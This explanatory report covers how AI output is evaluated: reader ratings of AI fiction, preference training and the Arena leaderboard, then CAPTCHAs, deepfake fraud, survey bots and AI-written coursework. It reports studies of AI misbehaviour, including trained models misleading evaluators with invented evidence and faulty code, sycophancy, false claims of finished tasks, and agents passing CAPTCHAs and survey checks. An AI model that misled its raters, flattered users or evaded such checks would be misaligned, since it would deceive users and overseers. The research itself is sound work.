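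Readers rated both human and ChatGPT stories higher when they believed a person had written them. This belief added about 3% to the ratings of ChatGPT's stories, and those falsely labelled as human were rated highest of all. The label affected ratings less than the text did, so if the two effects add up, an honestly labelled ChatGPT story would still score slightly above an honestly labelled human one. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* also reports that people rate creative writing lower once they learn that AI produced it, and that the researchers' attempts to reduce this bias had little success.

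Il Foglio calls the preference for human authors an "aesthetic prejudice". That is fair about quality, because a label doesn't change the prose. But readers can have good reasons to care who wrote a story, for example if they want to know how another person sees the world. Weisberg likewise argues that writing has purposes beyond the finished text, such as self-expression and reflection.

The study's main weakness is that it used only six stories, three by humans and three by ChatGPT. With 1,682 readers, the researchers could estimate precisely how people responded to these stories, but three from each source are too few to represent human and AI fiction in general, however many people read them. If each ChatGPT story had an even chance of beating its human counterpart, all three would win one time in eight.

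An informal test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) had similar results. Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words online, four from ChatGPT and four by well-known authors, and 964 people voted, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Overall, voters' guesses were no better than chance. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first. One of the authors also took the test, got four out of five guesses wrong and chose two AI stories as the best. Lawrence stresses that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous. Because the human authors were well known, weak human writing is a less likely explanation for the results, although authors known for long novels may not be at their best in 350 words.

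Researchers who compare stories in bulk find differences that these readers missed. A team from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind analysed more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. AI stories tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human ones had more complicated timelines and more morally ambiguous choices. The models also had individual habits, such as GPT's frequent use of dream sequences.

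As of 2026, ordinary readers can't reliably identify short AI fiction, even though the text still contains signs that a machine wrote it. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of readout.

### When people rate the machine above the human

If people rate a system above human work, parity is no longer the top of the scale, and a further rise in the score may mean only that the output suits the raters' tastes better. ChatGPT's higher ratings could reflect better stories or easier reading. The researchers suggest that AI prose is clearer, more direct and more open about its themes, while human fiction leaves more for readers to infer (新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026)). Cameron Jones, who ran the Turing tests with Bergen, told reporters that models learn to be an "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual". Developers who train models on ratings will reinforce whatever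 raters like.

A system can also score well because the human work it is compared with is a poor reference. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that listeners preferred their speech system, StyleTTS 2, to recordings of a human audiobook reader. They suggested that this was because the recordings were cut from longer passages. A reader who stresses a word because of the previous paragraph sounds odd when listeners hear only one sentence. On recordings of people reading separate sentences, the system only matched the humans.

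Many automatic measures can penalise a machine for improving on human work. BLEU, long the standard score for machine translation, counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. If the machine uses a better phrase than the translator did, it loses points for the difference, just as it would for an error.

Developers could use better human work as the reference, but they would have to specify whose work. A system may write better than the average Reddit user and worse than a prize-winning novelist, so "human parity" can refer to many different levels of skill. Parity at one task also does not imply parity at another. Speech systems could match recordings of single sentences by 2022, but judges in spoken Turing tests still usually recognised even the best system as a machine.

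### Errors, whole documents and comprehension

Counting errors avoids the need for a human benchmark. In a 2021 study, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark every mistake in a translation, with the surrounding text visible. A major error, such as one that changes the meaning, usually carried a penalty of five points, and a minor error one point. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, although online workers had rated some machine translations above human ones.

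Having professionals count errors would still work if machines became better than people, because a translation with two errors is better than one with five, whoever wrote them. Developers can also use the errors to see what to fix. But professionals are expensive and disagree about what counts as an error. The method also suits translation better than fiction, because a translator can check a sentence against the original, whereas a story can be dull without containing any mistakes.

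Judging whole documents reveals inconsistent names, lost references and contradictions, which matter more as single sentences improve. But a rater who could score 30 separate sentences may give only one verdict on a 30-sentence article, so a small study will often find no significant difference. Researchers who switch to documents therefore need equivalence tests even more, because without them they may mistake a lack of data for parity.

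For fiction, even a whole story may be too small a sample to judge a model by. A reader who enjoys one story's plot can't know that the same model's next 20 stories will have similar plots. To test for this, researchers could ask people to read several stories from each source and rate their variety as well as their quality.

Comprehension tests measure whether people understand the output. Listeners can write down what a synthetic voice said, and researchers can count the wrong words. Readers of a translated medicine leaflet can answer questions about the dose. If a machine beats a human on such a test, the result is still easy to interpret, because it is better when more people get the dose right.

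When a comprehension test is used to judge a translation, the correct answers have to come from the original text. If a leaflet says "every eight hours" and the translation says "eight times a day", readers will understand the translation but take too much medicine. Comprehension scores also can't rise further once nearly everyone answers every question correctly, so a flat voice may score as well as an expressive one. Comprehension tests are a poor way to judge fiction, because a story that explains its own meaning would score higher than one that leaves readers to work it out.

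## Preference ratings used to train and rank AI models

Developers use people's preferences to train and evaluate chatbots. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model to produce more of the kind of answer people chose in side-by-side comparisons. Public leaderboards use similar choices to rank finished models.

Raters need to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. If they can't, training rewards the appearance of quality, and leaderboards rank models by it. Raters don't need to know who or what wrote an answer, and in most comparisons an AI wrote both.

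### From choices to a trained model

The developer starts with a prompt, such as a question about tax, and has the model write two answers. A person reads both and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer looks for scores that would explain them. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and P is the probability that a rater chooses A. P depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% when A's score is higher by 2.

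People can't rate every answer a chatbot might write, so the developer trains a second AI system, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The developer adjusts the model until its scores, converted to probabilities, make the choices people made as likely as possible. It can then score any number of new answers without human help.

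In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from how it wrote before. Developers can also leave the chatbot unchanged and use best-of-N selection, where it writes, say, 16 answers to each prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

### The same formula on leaderboards

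The best-known leaderboard, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per model instead of one per answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is better than counting wins because a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one, and because two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never matched against each other. But the method assumes that the votes are a fair sample and that preferences are consistent, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A would also beat C.

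Arena rescales the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that in the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 (±4). A two-point lead means voters would prefer the leader about 50.3% of the time. The table shows roughly how many direct votes it takes to distinguish such small preferences from an even split.

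| Share who prefer the better model | Lead in Arena points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 100 |
| 55% | 35 | 380 |
| 52% | 14 | 2,400 |
| 51% | 7 | 9,600 |
| 50.3% | 2 | More than 100,000 |

With 2,400 votes, the margin of error is two percentage points, just enough to distinguish 52% from 50%. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many votes. At either sample size, a real preference of the corresponding size would still fail to reach statistical significance about half the time, so a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about twice as many votes.

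The leading models are so close that a few votes can change which ones rank highest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, a 2025 study of leaderboard rankings, found that removing a very small share of the votes can be enough.

### Noise and shared errors

More votes help if raters make mistakes at random. If some click the wrong button or stop paying attention, the better answer's share of the votes moves towards 50%, but it still wins once there are enough votes.

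If raters tend to make the same mistake, adding more of them only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer to a medical question sounds hesitant, a wrong one sounds confident, and each rater has only a 45% chance of choosing the correct one. The majority of 101 independent raters will be right about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 will be right less than 0.1% of the time.

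Training can turn a small shared error into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results to total 100%. β measures how strongly the developer trains the model towards high rewards.

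Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training and otherwise corrects it, and that 52% of raters prefer the answer that agrees. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing earns only 0.08 more reward than correcting. After training, the chatbot agrees 49% of the time with β at 10 and 83% with β at 30. A bias so small that it takes 2,400 votes to detect can therefore change the chatbot's usual response from correcting the false belief to agreeing with it.

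This kind of training can only amplify behaviour that the model already shows. If the chatbot never agreed with the false belief before training, the 52% preference would have no effect. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic.

Raters' choices may also be less firm than the method assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between paired AI answers and justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

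The swaps suggest that many choices reflect weak preferences, which people can easily justify either way. They don't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swaps came after people had chosen. The participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of the pairs, which came from a widely used training dataset.

Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the choices reversed. Reversing the choices in the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them in the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. This is worrying because raters are least reliable on close pairs.

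Developers might not notice the damage from unreliable preference ratings. In one test, Wu reversed half of the choices at random, which left no information about quality, then trained a reward model on them and used it for best-of-N selection. With more answers to select from, the top score rose, but the selected answers were no better than ones picked at random.

### Wrong answers that people find more convincing

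In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead real evaluators. They used small open models, far weaker than today's, and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

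In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests on it. The researchers had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for this task. They had noticed that students usually tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
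|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option question, which is worse than chance.

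The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Their arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their made-up evidence was more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models were correct more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore probably caused the problem.

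The time limit probably explains much of the reading result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The questions weren't beyond human ability, since people with unlimited time had supplied the dataset's correct answers. But many people whose votes developers use for training also spend very little time on each answer, and Wen and colleagues give one minute as an example.

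Later work supports the general finding. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study of misleading language in chatbots, compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, it also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this made language models more sycophantic in every set-up tested.

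### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

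OpenAI had also tested the update before release, with good results in its standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the standard tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, they will probably also prefer the more flattering model in a trial. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and block releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good.

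### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues argued in April 2025 that Arena's rules favoured large companies. Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and also submits models to Arena.

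Picking the best of many scores would inflate the result even if the versions were identical. The researchers entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best score from 27 identical versions would be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena replied that the two scores were within the expected margin of error, that any developer could test privately, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It also disputed the size of the effect, which Singh and colleagues' simulation put at about 100 points for testing ten versions, although another passage in their paper gives about 50 points for 20. Arena said these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as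 new votes came in.

Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but new votes don't remove the effect of choosing a version that voters really prefer. Arena sees that choice as helping developers find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see it as fitting models to the leaderboard. Which view is correct depends on whether voters prefer a version because it is better or only because it seems better, which the votes can't show.

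Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. Arena's first reply disappointed the programmer Simon Willison because it didn't address the main complaint, that developers could submit dozens of models and quietly drop the ones with lower scores.

Arena has since added a ranking that doesn't depend only on which answer people like. It covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). False reports of success illustrate the problem with preference votes, since they will please anyone who doesn't check the work.

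### Expert raters and written rubrics

Experts can catch errors that other people miss, as professional translators did when online workers had rated machine translations above human ones. Expert testers at OpenAI also noticed something was wrong with the GPT-4o update. But experts need time as well as knowledge. The students in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced programmers, and they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. A developer who needs hundreds of thousands of comparisons can rarely afford to pay experts to spend an hour on each.

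A written rubric replaces the single question "Which is better?" with a list of specific questions. For HealthBench, a 2025 test, OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations, and an AI model checks each answer against them. This uses the experts' time well because they write the criteria once and the developer can reuse them for any number of answers.

Rubrics make it harder for a pleasant tone to hide a missing warning, but the wording of each criterion matters. "Supports its claim with evidence" would reward the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They would earn no credit under "Every quotation appears in the passage", which a computer could check. A rubric also can't penalise a mistake that its writers didn't foresee, and training may produce bad answers that satisfy every item.

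### AI critics, judges and debate

An AI critic can point out possible errors for a human rater to check. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that their critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone. Wen and colleagues caution that few studies have tried these methods on subtle errors that mislead people, the kind that matter most here.

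Some developers let an AI model choose the better answer. This is cheap, but one model's verdicts all share its biases, so a thousand of them are not equivalent to votes from a thousand people. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, for example, length consistently misled GPT-4 when it had to pick the human's answer.

AI judges can also be easy to sway. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always corrected this. But when Wu described their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical model switched 91% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may switch less often.

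In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues (2024) tried this with questions from the same dataset as Wen and colleagues' reading task. The human judges couldn't read the passages, but the debaters could quote from them, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. The judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

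The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that an AI model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues' training made evaluators less accurate. The results probably differed because each debater had an opponent who could expose a misleading argument. The verified quotations must also have helped, since a debater couldn't invent evidence. Debate may work less well on questions that no short quotation can settle, such as whether a company should enter a new market.

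### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers can avoid human judgement in training if software can check whether an answer is correct. A program either passes a set of tests or fails, however elegant it looks. But the check has to cover what the developer wants. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task was also automatic, but passing two simple tests didn't ensure that a program worked.

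Mathematics has much stricter checks. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, along with Lean code for many of the proofs (OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers cover 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%.

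About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A human reader can easily miss a sign error in a long, otherwise convincing proof, but Lean would reject the step that contained it.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement is the theorem they care about. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version that refers only to "natural numbers" is false.

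Nobody could prove that version in Lean, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the code said only that some numbers a, b and c don't satisfy the equation, a model could prove it with a = b = c = 1, and Lean would accept the proof.

Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result at all. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main result, and Xena suspects OpenAI released the papers before all the code was complete. But someone who saw only that a paper "has Lean code" could easily be misled.

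A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the statements quickly, but some statements depend on a huge number of definitions. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The theorem's statement in Lean relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, written by AI, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

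Someone also has to run the code to check a Lean proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had at least one bug of a kind that could let a false proof through.

Even a perfect check of a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is important, whether the paper credits earlier work or whether anyone can understand the argument. OpenAI has promised to improve citations and explanations in future releases. It would be hard to train a model on these qualities without relying on someone's judgement again, and a paper can seem clear when it isn't. But readers can now disagree about how well a paper explains its proof without wondering whether the proof is correct.

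### When the user's preference is the right target

For matters of taste, it makes sense to train a model on what users prefer. If someone asks for a birthday poem and likes the result, there is no hidden error for them to miss. An expert who finds the poem sentimental has different taste from the user, who is the one giving it to a friend. The same reasoning applies to how natural a synthetic voice sounds, or whether readers enjoy ChatGPT's short stories more than those written by people.

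People's tastes differ, and a single reward model combines them into one score. Suppose 60% of users prefer long answers, 40% prefer short ones, and before training the model writes both equally often. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula with β at 10, the trained model would write long answers 98% of the time, so the minority would almost never get the short answers it prefers. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI similarly wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

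Letting users choose a style, or having the chatbot remember what they like, would better serve users with minority preferences. It could also lead the chatbot to tailor its flattery to each user. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

What people want may also change after they vote. A user about to quit their job in anger may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages them and regret it a month later. Asking again then would give better evidence of what that user wants, but few people would answer, and the developer would have to wait.

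Most answers also involve both taste and fact. A person who asks about a tax deduction may prefer a friendly tone, and the chatbot should respect that, but their preference doesn't affect whether the deduction exists. A single vote covers both tone and accuracy, so a friendly wrong answer can beat a dry correct one. Developers can reduce this problem by first rejecting answers that fail a factual check, then using people's votes to choose among the rest.

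## Checks that a person is present or did the work

A lecturer marking an essay needs to know who or what wrote it, and an accountant who receives payment instructions on a video call needs to know who is giving them. Websites and survey companies want to deal with people rather than machines. The usual checks in all four settings assume either that a machine can't do what a person does or that somebody will notice the difference.

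### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as copying distorted letters or moving a jigsaw piece into place, that a website requires a visitor to solve before opening an account or buying a ticket. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes it as a "reverse Turing test", because the judge is a machine. A CAPTCHA works only if the puzzle is easy for nearly everyone and hard for software.

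That was still true of many puzzles in May 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and AI agents that can operate a web browser on 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and every agent did far worse. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages. Four models solved every distorted-text puzzle, the oldest kind. The two studies used different puzzles, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but agents have clearly caught up a great deal, and developers have released stronger models since.

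Websites can respond with harder puzzles. On the hard versions, the best score in Song and colleagues' test fell to 62.0%. In another version, software also checked whether the visitor had solved the puzzle in a plausible way, and the best score was 45.0%. Even these puzzles are poor barriers if a site allows several attempts. An agent that solves 45% of puzzles would get through within three attempts about 83% of the time if each attempt brought a new, randomly chosen puzzle.

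Even in the 2025 test, people failed about one puzzle in 15. If a site makes its puzzles harder in order to keep out agents, it will also turn away more human customers, probably starting with those who have poor eyesight.

### Familiar faces on a video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, got a message asking for a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but was reassured by a video call with people who appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues. Fraudsters had impersonated everyone else on the call, according to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post, and Arup lost HK$200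 million (US$25.6 million).

A video call works as an identity check only if a live conversation with someone the viewer knows is too hard to fake. Here the employee was right to be suspicious at first, and the call removed that suspicion. Seeing several colleagues may have felt like independent confirmation, but the same fraudsters controlled all of them, so the extra faces added little evidence.

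The fraud came to light when the employee raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. Doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. Calling back on a known number applies this idea. Before sending money, the employee hangs up, finds the executive's number in the company directory rather than in the message, and calls to confirm. The check depends on who controls that phone line, so it doesn't matter how convincing the face on the screen was.

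False alarms do little harm, because a genuine finance chief loses only a few minutes. Suppose a company calls back about 10,000 large payments a year, and each call takes ten minutes of staff time, worth $10. That costs $100,000 a year, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one loss like Arup's every 250 years. But it slows down urgent payments, and it fails if the executive can't be reached or a fraudster has taken over the phone.

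Device keys are another replacement. A phone or a small plug-in security key stores a secret number that never leaves it. To check for the device, the company's system sends it a fresh random number, the device signs this number using the secret, and the system verifies the signature. A fake face or voice doesn't help an attacker produce the signature. But the check shows only that the device is present, not who is holding it. Companies also have to buy the keys and replace lost ones. If a helpdesk issues a new key to anyone who sounds like the employee, the check again depends on recognising a voice.

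### Survey respondents

Researchers pay many people to answer surveys online, and many surveys include a few questions to check that respondents are paying attention. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed these checks to catch careless people, not software that adapts to the checks. *Public opinion trends in American society* recounts that in 2025 Westwood built a fairly basic AI agent that passed nearly all of the common checks and could change a survey's results.

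Westwood's experiment showed that AI could pose as survey respondents but not how often it did. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure this. They first gave 12 possible tests to AI agents and to 211 people whom they met in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the people failed them. The five best tests together caught every commercial agent that had only simple instructions, and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people. These tests looked for signs that AI completes a survey differently from a person, rather than for things that AI can't do.

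The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on a platform that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

These figures include some real people. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people online as well, about 3.7% of the Prolific respondents were agents, and nearly two in five of those flagged there were human. On Mechanical Turk, only about one flagged respondent in 28 would be human. The tests are therefore much less reliable as grounds for rejecting an individual on Prolific, where agents are rarer. The real number of agents could be lower on both platforms, because people answering at home may paste in text or look things up, which can make them fail the tests.

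The best single test flagged none of the people tested in person and 1.5% of Prolific respondents. Using all five tests raised those figures to 2.4% and 6.0%.

An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that passed all four tests it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Nobody could profit at those prices, but someone who wanted to distort a political poll might be willing to pay.

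No test of presence can solve the problem that a real respondent may ask a chatbot for the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't contradict the 6.0% that Zhang and colleagues found, because their tests look mainly for agents that complete the whole survey, and some participants in the pilot may have had innocent reasons to copy or paste.

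Westwood suggests that researchers rely more on other methods, including face-to-face interviews. Two major US surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, have virtually no fake respondents in their face-to-face interviews. But interviewers have to travel and can speak to only one household at a time, so a researcher with a small budget would get far fewer answers.

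### Coursework

When students write essays or take exams at home, universities rely on markers to notice work that isn't the student's own. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested this at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They set up accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students and submitted 63 exams written entirely by GPT-4, which were marked alongside 1,134 from real students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, raised concerns about four of the 63 and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The other 94% went unnoticed, and the AI's grades were on average about half a degree class higher than the students'.

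The AI did worse than students in the one final-year module, though it submitted only three essays there. The experiment can't show how often markers suspected honest students, because nobody knows which real students had used AI, and the researchers think many probably had.

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) discusses an estimate that more than half of Australian university assignments involve AI. It warns that such estimates show only that AI probably helped with the writing, not that a student broke a rule, because some courses allow AI use if students disclose it. A marker who correctly recognises AI text may therefore still be wrong to suspect misconduct.

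### People accused of using AI

Y94 (2025) reports that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating them. It had relied on AI-detection software, which it stopped using in March 2025. Bergin (2025) describes a nursing student who was accused while applying for graduate jobs. The investigation lasted six months, during which the student's transcript was marked "results withheld".

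Universities dismiss some cases against guilty students and may punish some innocent ones. Wrongful punishment is more likely if students have to prove that they wrote their own work, as some have had to, according to the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust*.

Several students have overturned such decisions in 2026. In January, a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, whom it had accused of using AI to write an essay. Newsday reports that the judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". According to the law firm LCW, the university had broken its own rules and hadn't properly addressed contrary evidence from AI detectors that Newby had submitted. CBS News reports that Newby had written the paper with help from the university's tutors. In *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing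 in assignments*, Wallace (2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student who got an F for alleged AI use also won an appeal.

Even good evidence of AI use doesn't always prove cheating. The Dutch Council of State cleared a student of fraud although the thesis contained AI "hallucinations", or invented material, but was less lenient with two others, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Sweden's research misconduct committee dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI whose book allegedly contained invented references and other signs of AI use. A dismissal doesn't establish who wrote a text, so readers may still have doubts.

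Being investigated for academic misconduct is itself a harm. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey of 22 students who had been investigated. That is too few to show how common such anxiety is.

Markers could catch more AI-written work by being more suspicious, but they would also wrongly suspect more honest students. The table shows how many more for a hypothetical marker whose ability to tell the two apart stays the same (d′ = 1) and who reads 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI against the rules. The hit rate in the first row is about the same as that of the markers in the Reading study.

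| How suspicious the marker is | AI essays caught, of 100 | Honest students accused, of 900 | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Somewhat | 26 | 45 | 37% |
| Suspicious | 50 | 143 | 26% |
| Very suspicious | 80 | 393 | 17% |

To catch half of the cheats instead of 6%, the marker has to accuse 143 honest students instead of five.

How suspicious a checker should be depends on what happens to the people they flag. An executive who gets an unnecessary call loses a few minutes. A survey respondent whose answers are thrown out may lose a dollar, but a student may lose a job or a degree. A university could reasonably ask many students to talk through their essays, as long as it didn't treat the request as an accusation or withhold their results.

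### Supervised and oral exams

Scarfe and colleagues describe a return to supervised exams as a simple remedy. An invigilator can see who is writing and what they are using, so nobody has to guess from the prose who or what wrote it. But supervised exams require rooms and staff, and they are a worse experience for students with mental health conditions or responsibilities that make it hard to come to campus. They also can't replace a project that takes several weeks. Scarfe and colleagues expect that universities will eventually have to build AI into some assessments rather than try to exclude it.

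An oral exam can test whether students understand the work they handed in. But giving twenty minutes to each of the 295 students in the largest module at Reading would take one examiner about 98 hours. Nervous students and those speaking a second language may do worse than they deserve. A student who has carefully studied an AI-written essay might pass, although they would at least have learned the material.

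Universities are already moving away from judging the finished text. The University of Sydney introduced a new assessment framework in 2025. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reports that US universities are turning away from detection software.

### How a personhood credential works

A website with millions of anonymous users can't supervise them all. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital certificate that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The certificate relies on the fact that AI can't turn up somewhere in person or forge modern cryptography, however lifelike its output becomes.

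The credential can work in several ways. In one possible design, a user called Maria would get and use one as follows:

1. Maria shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that it hasn't already given her a credential.
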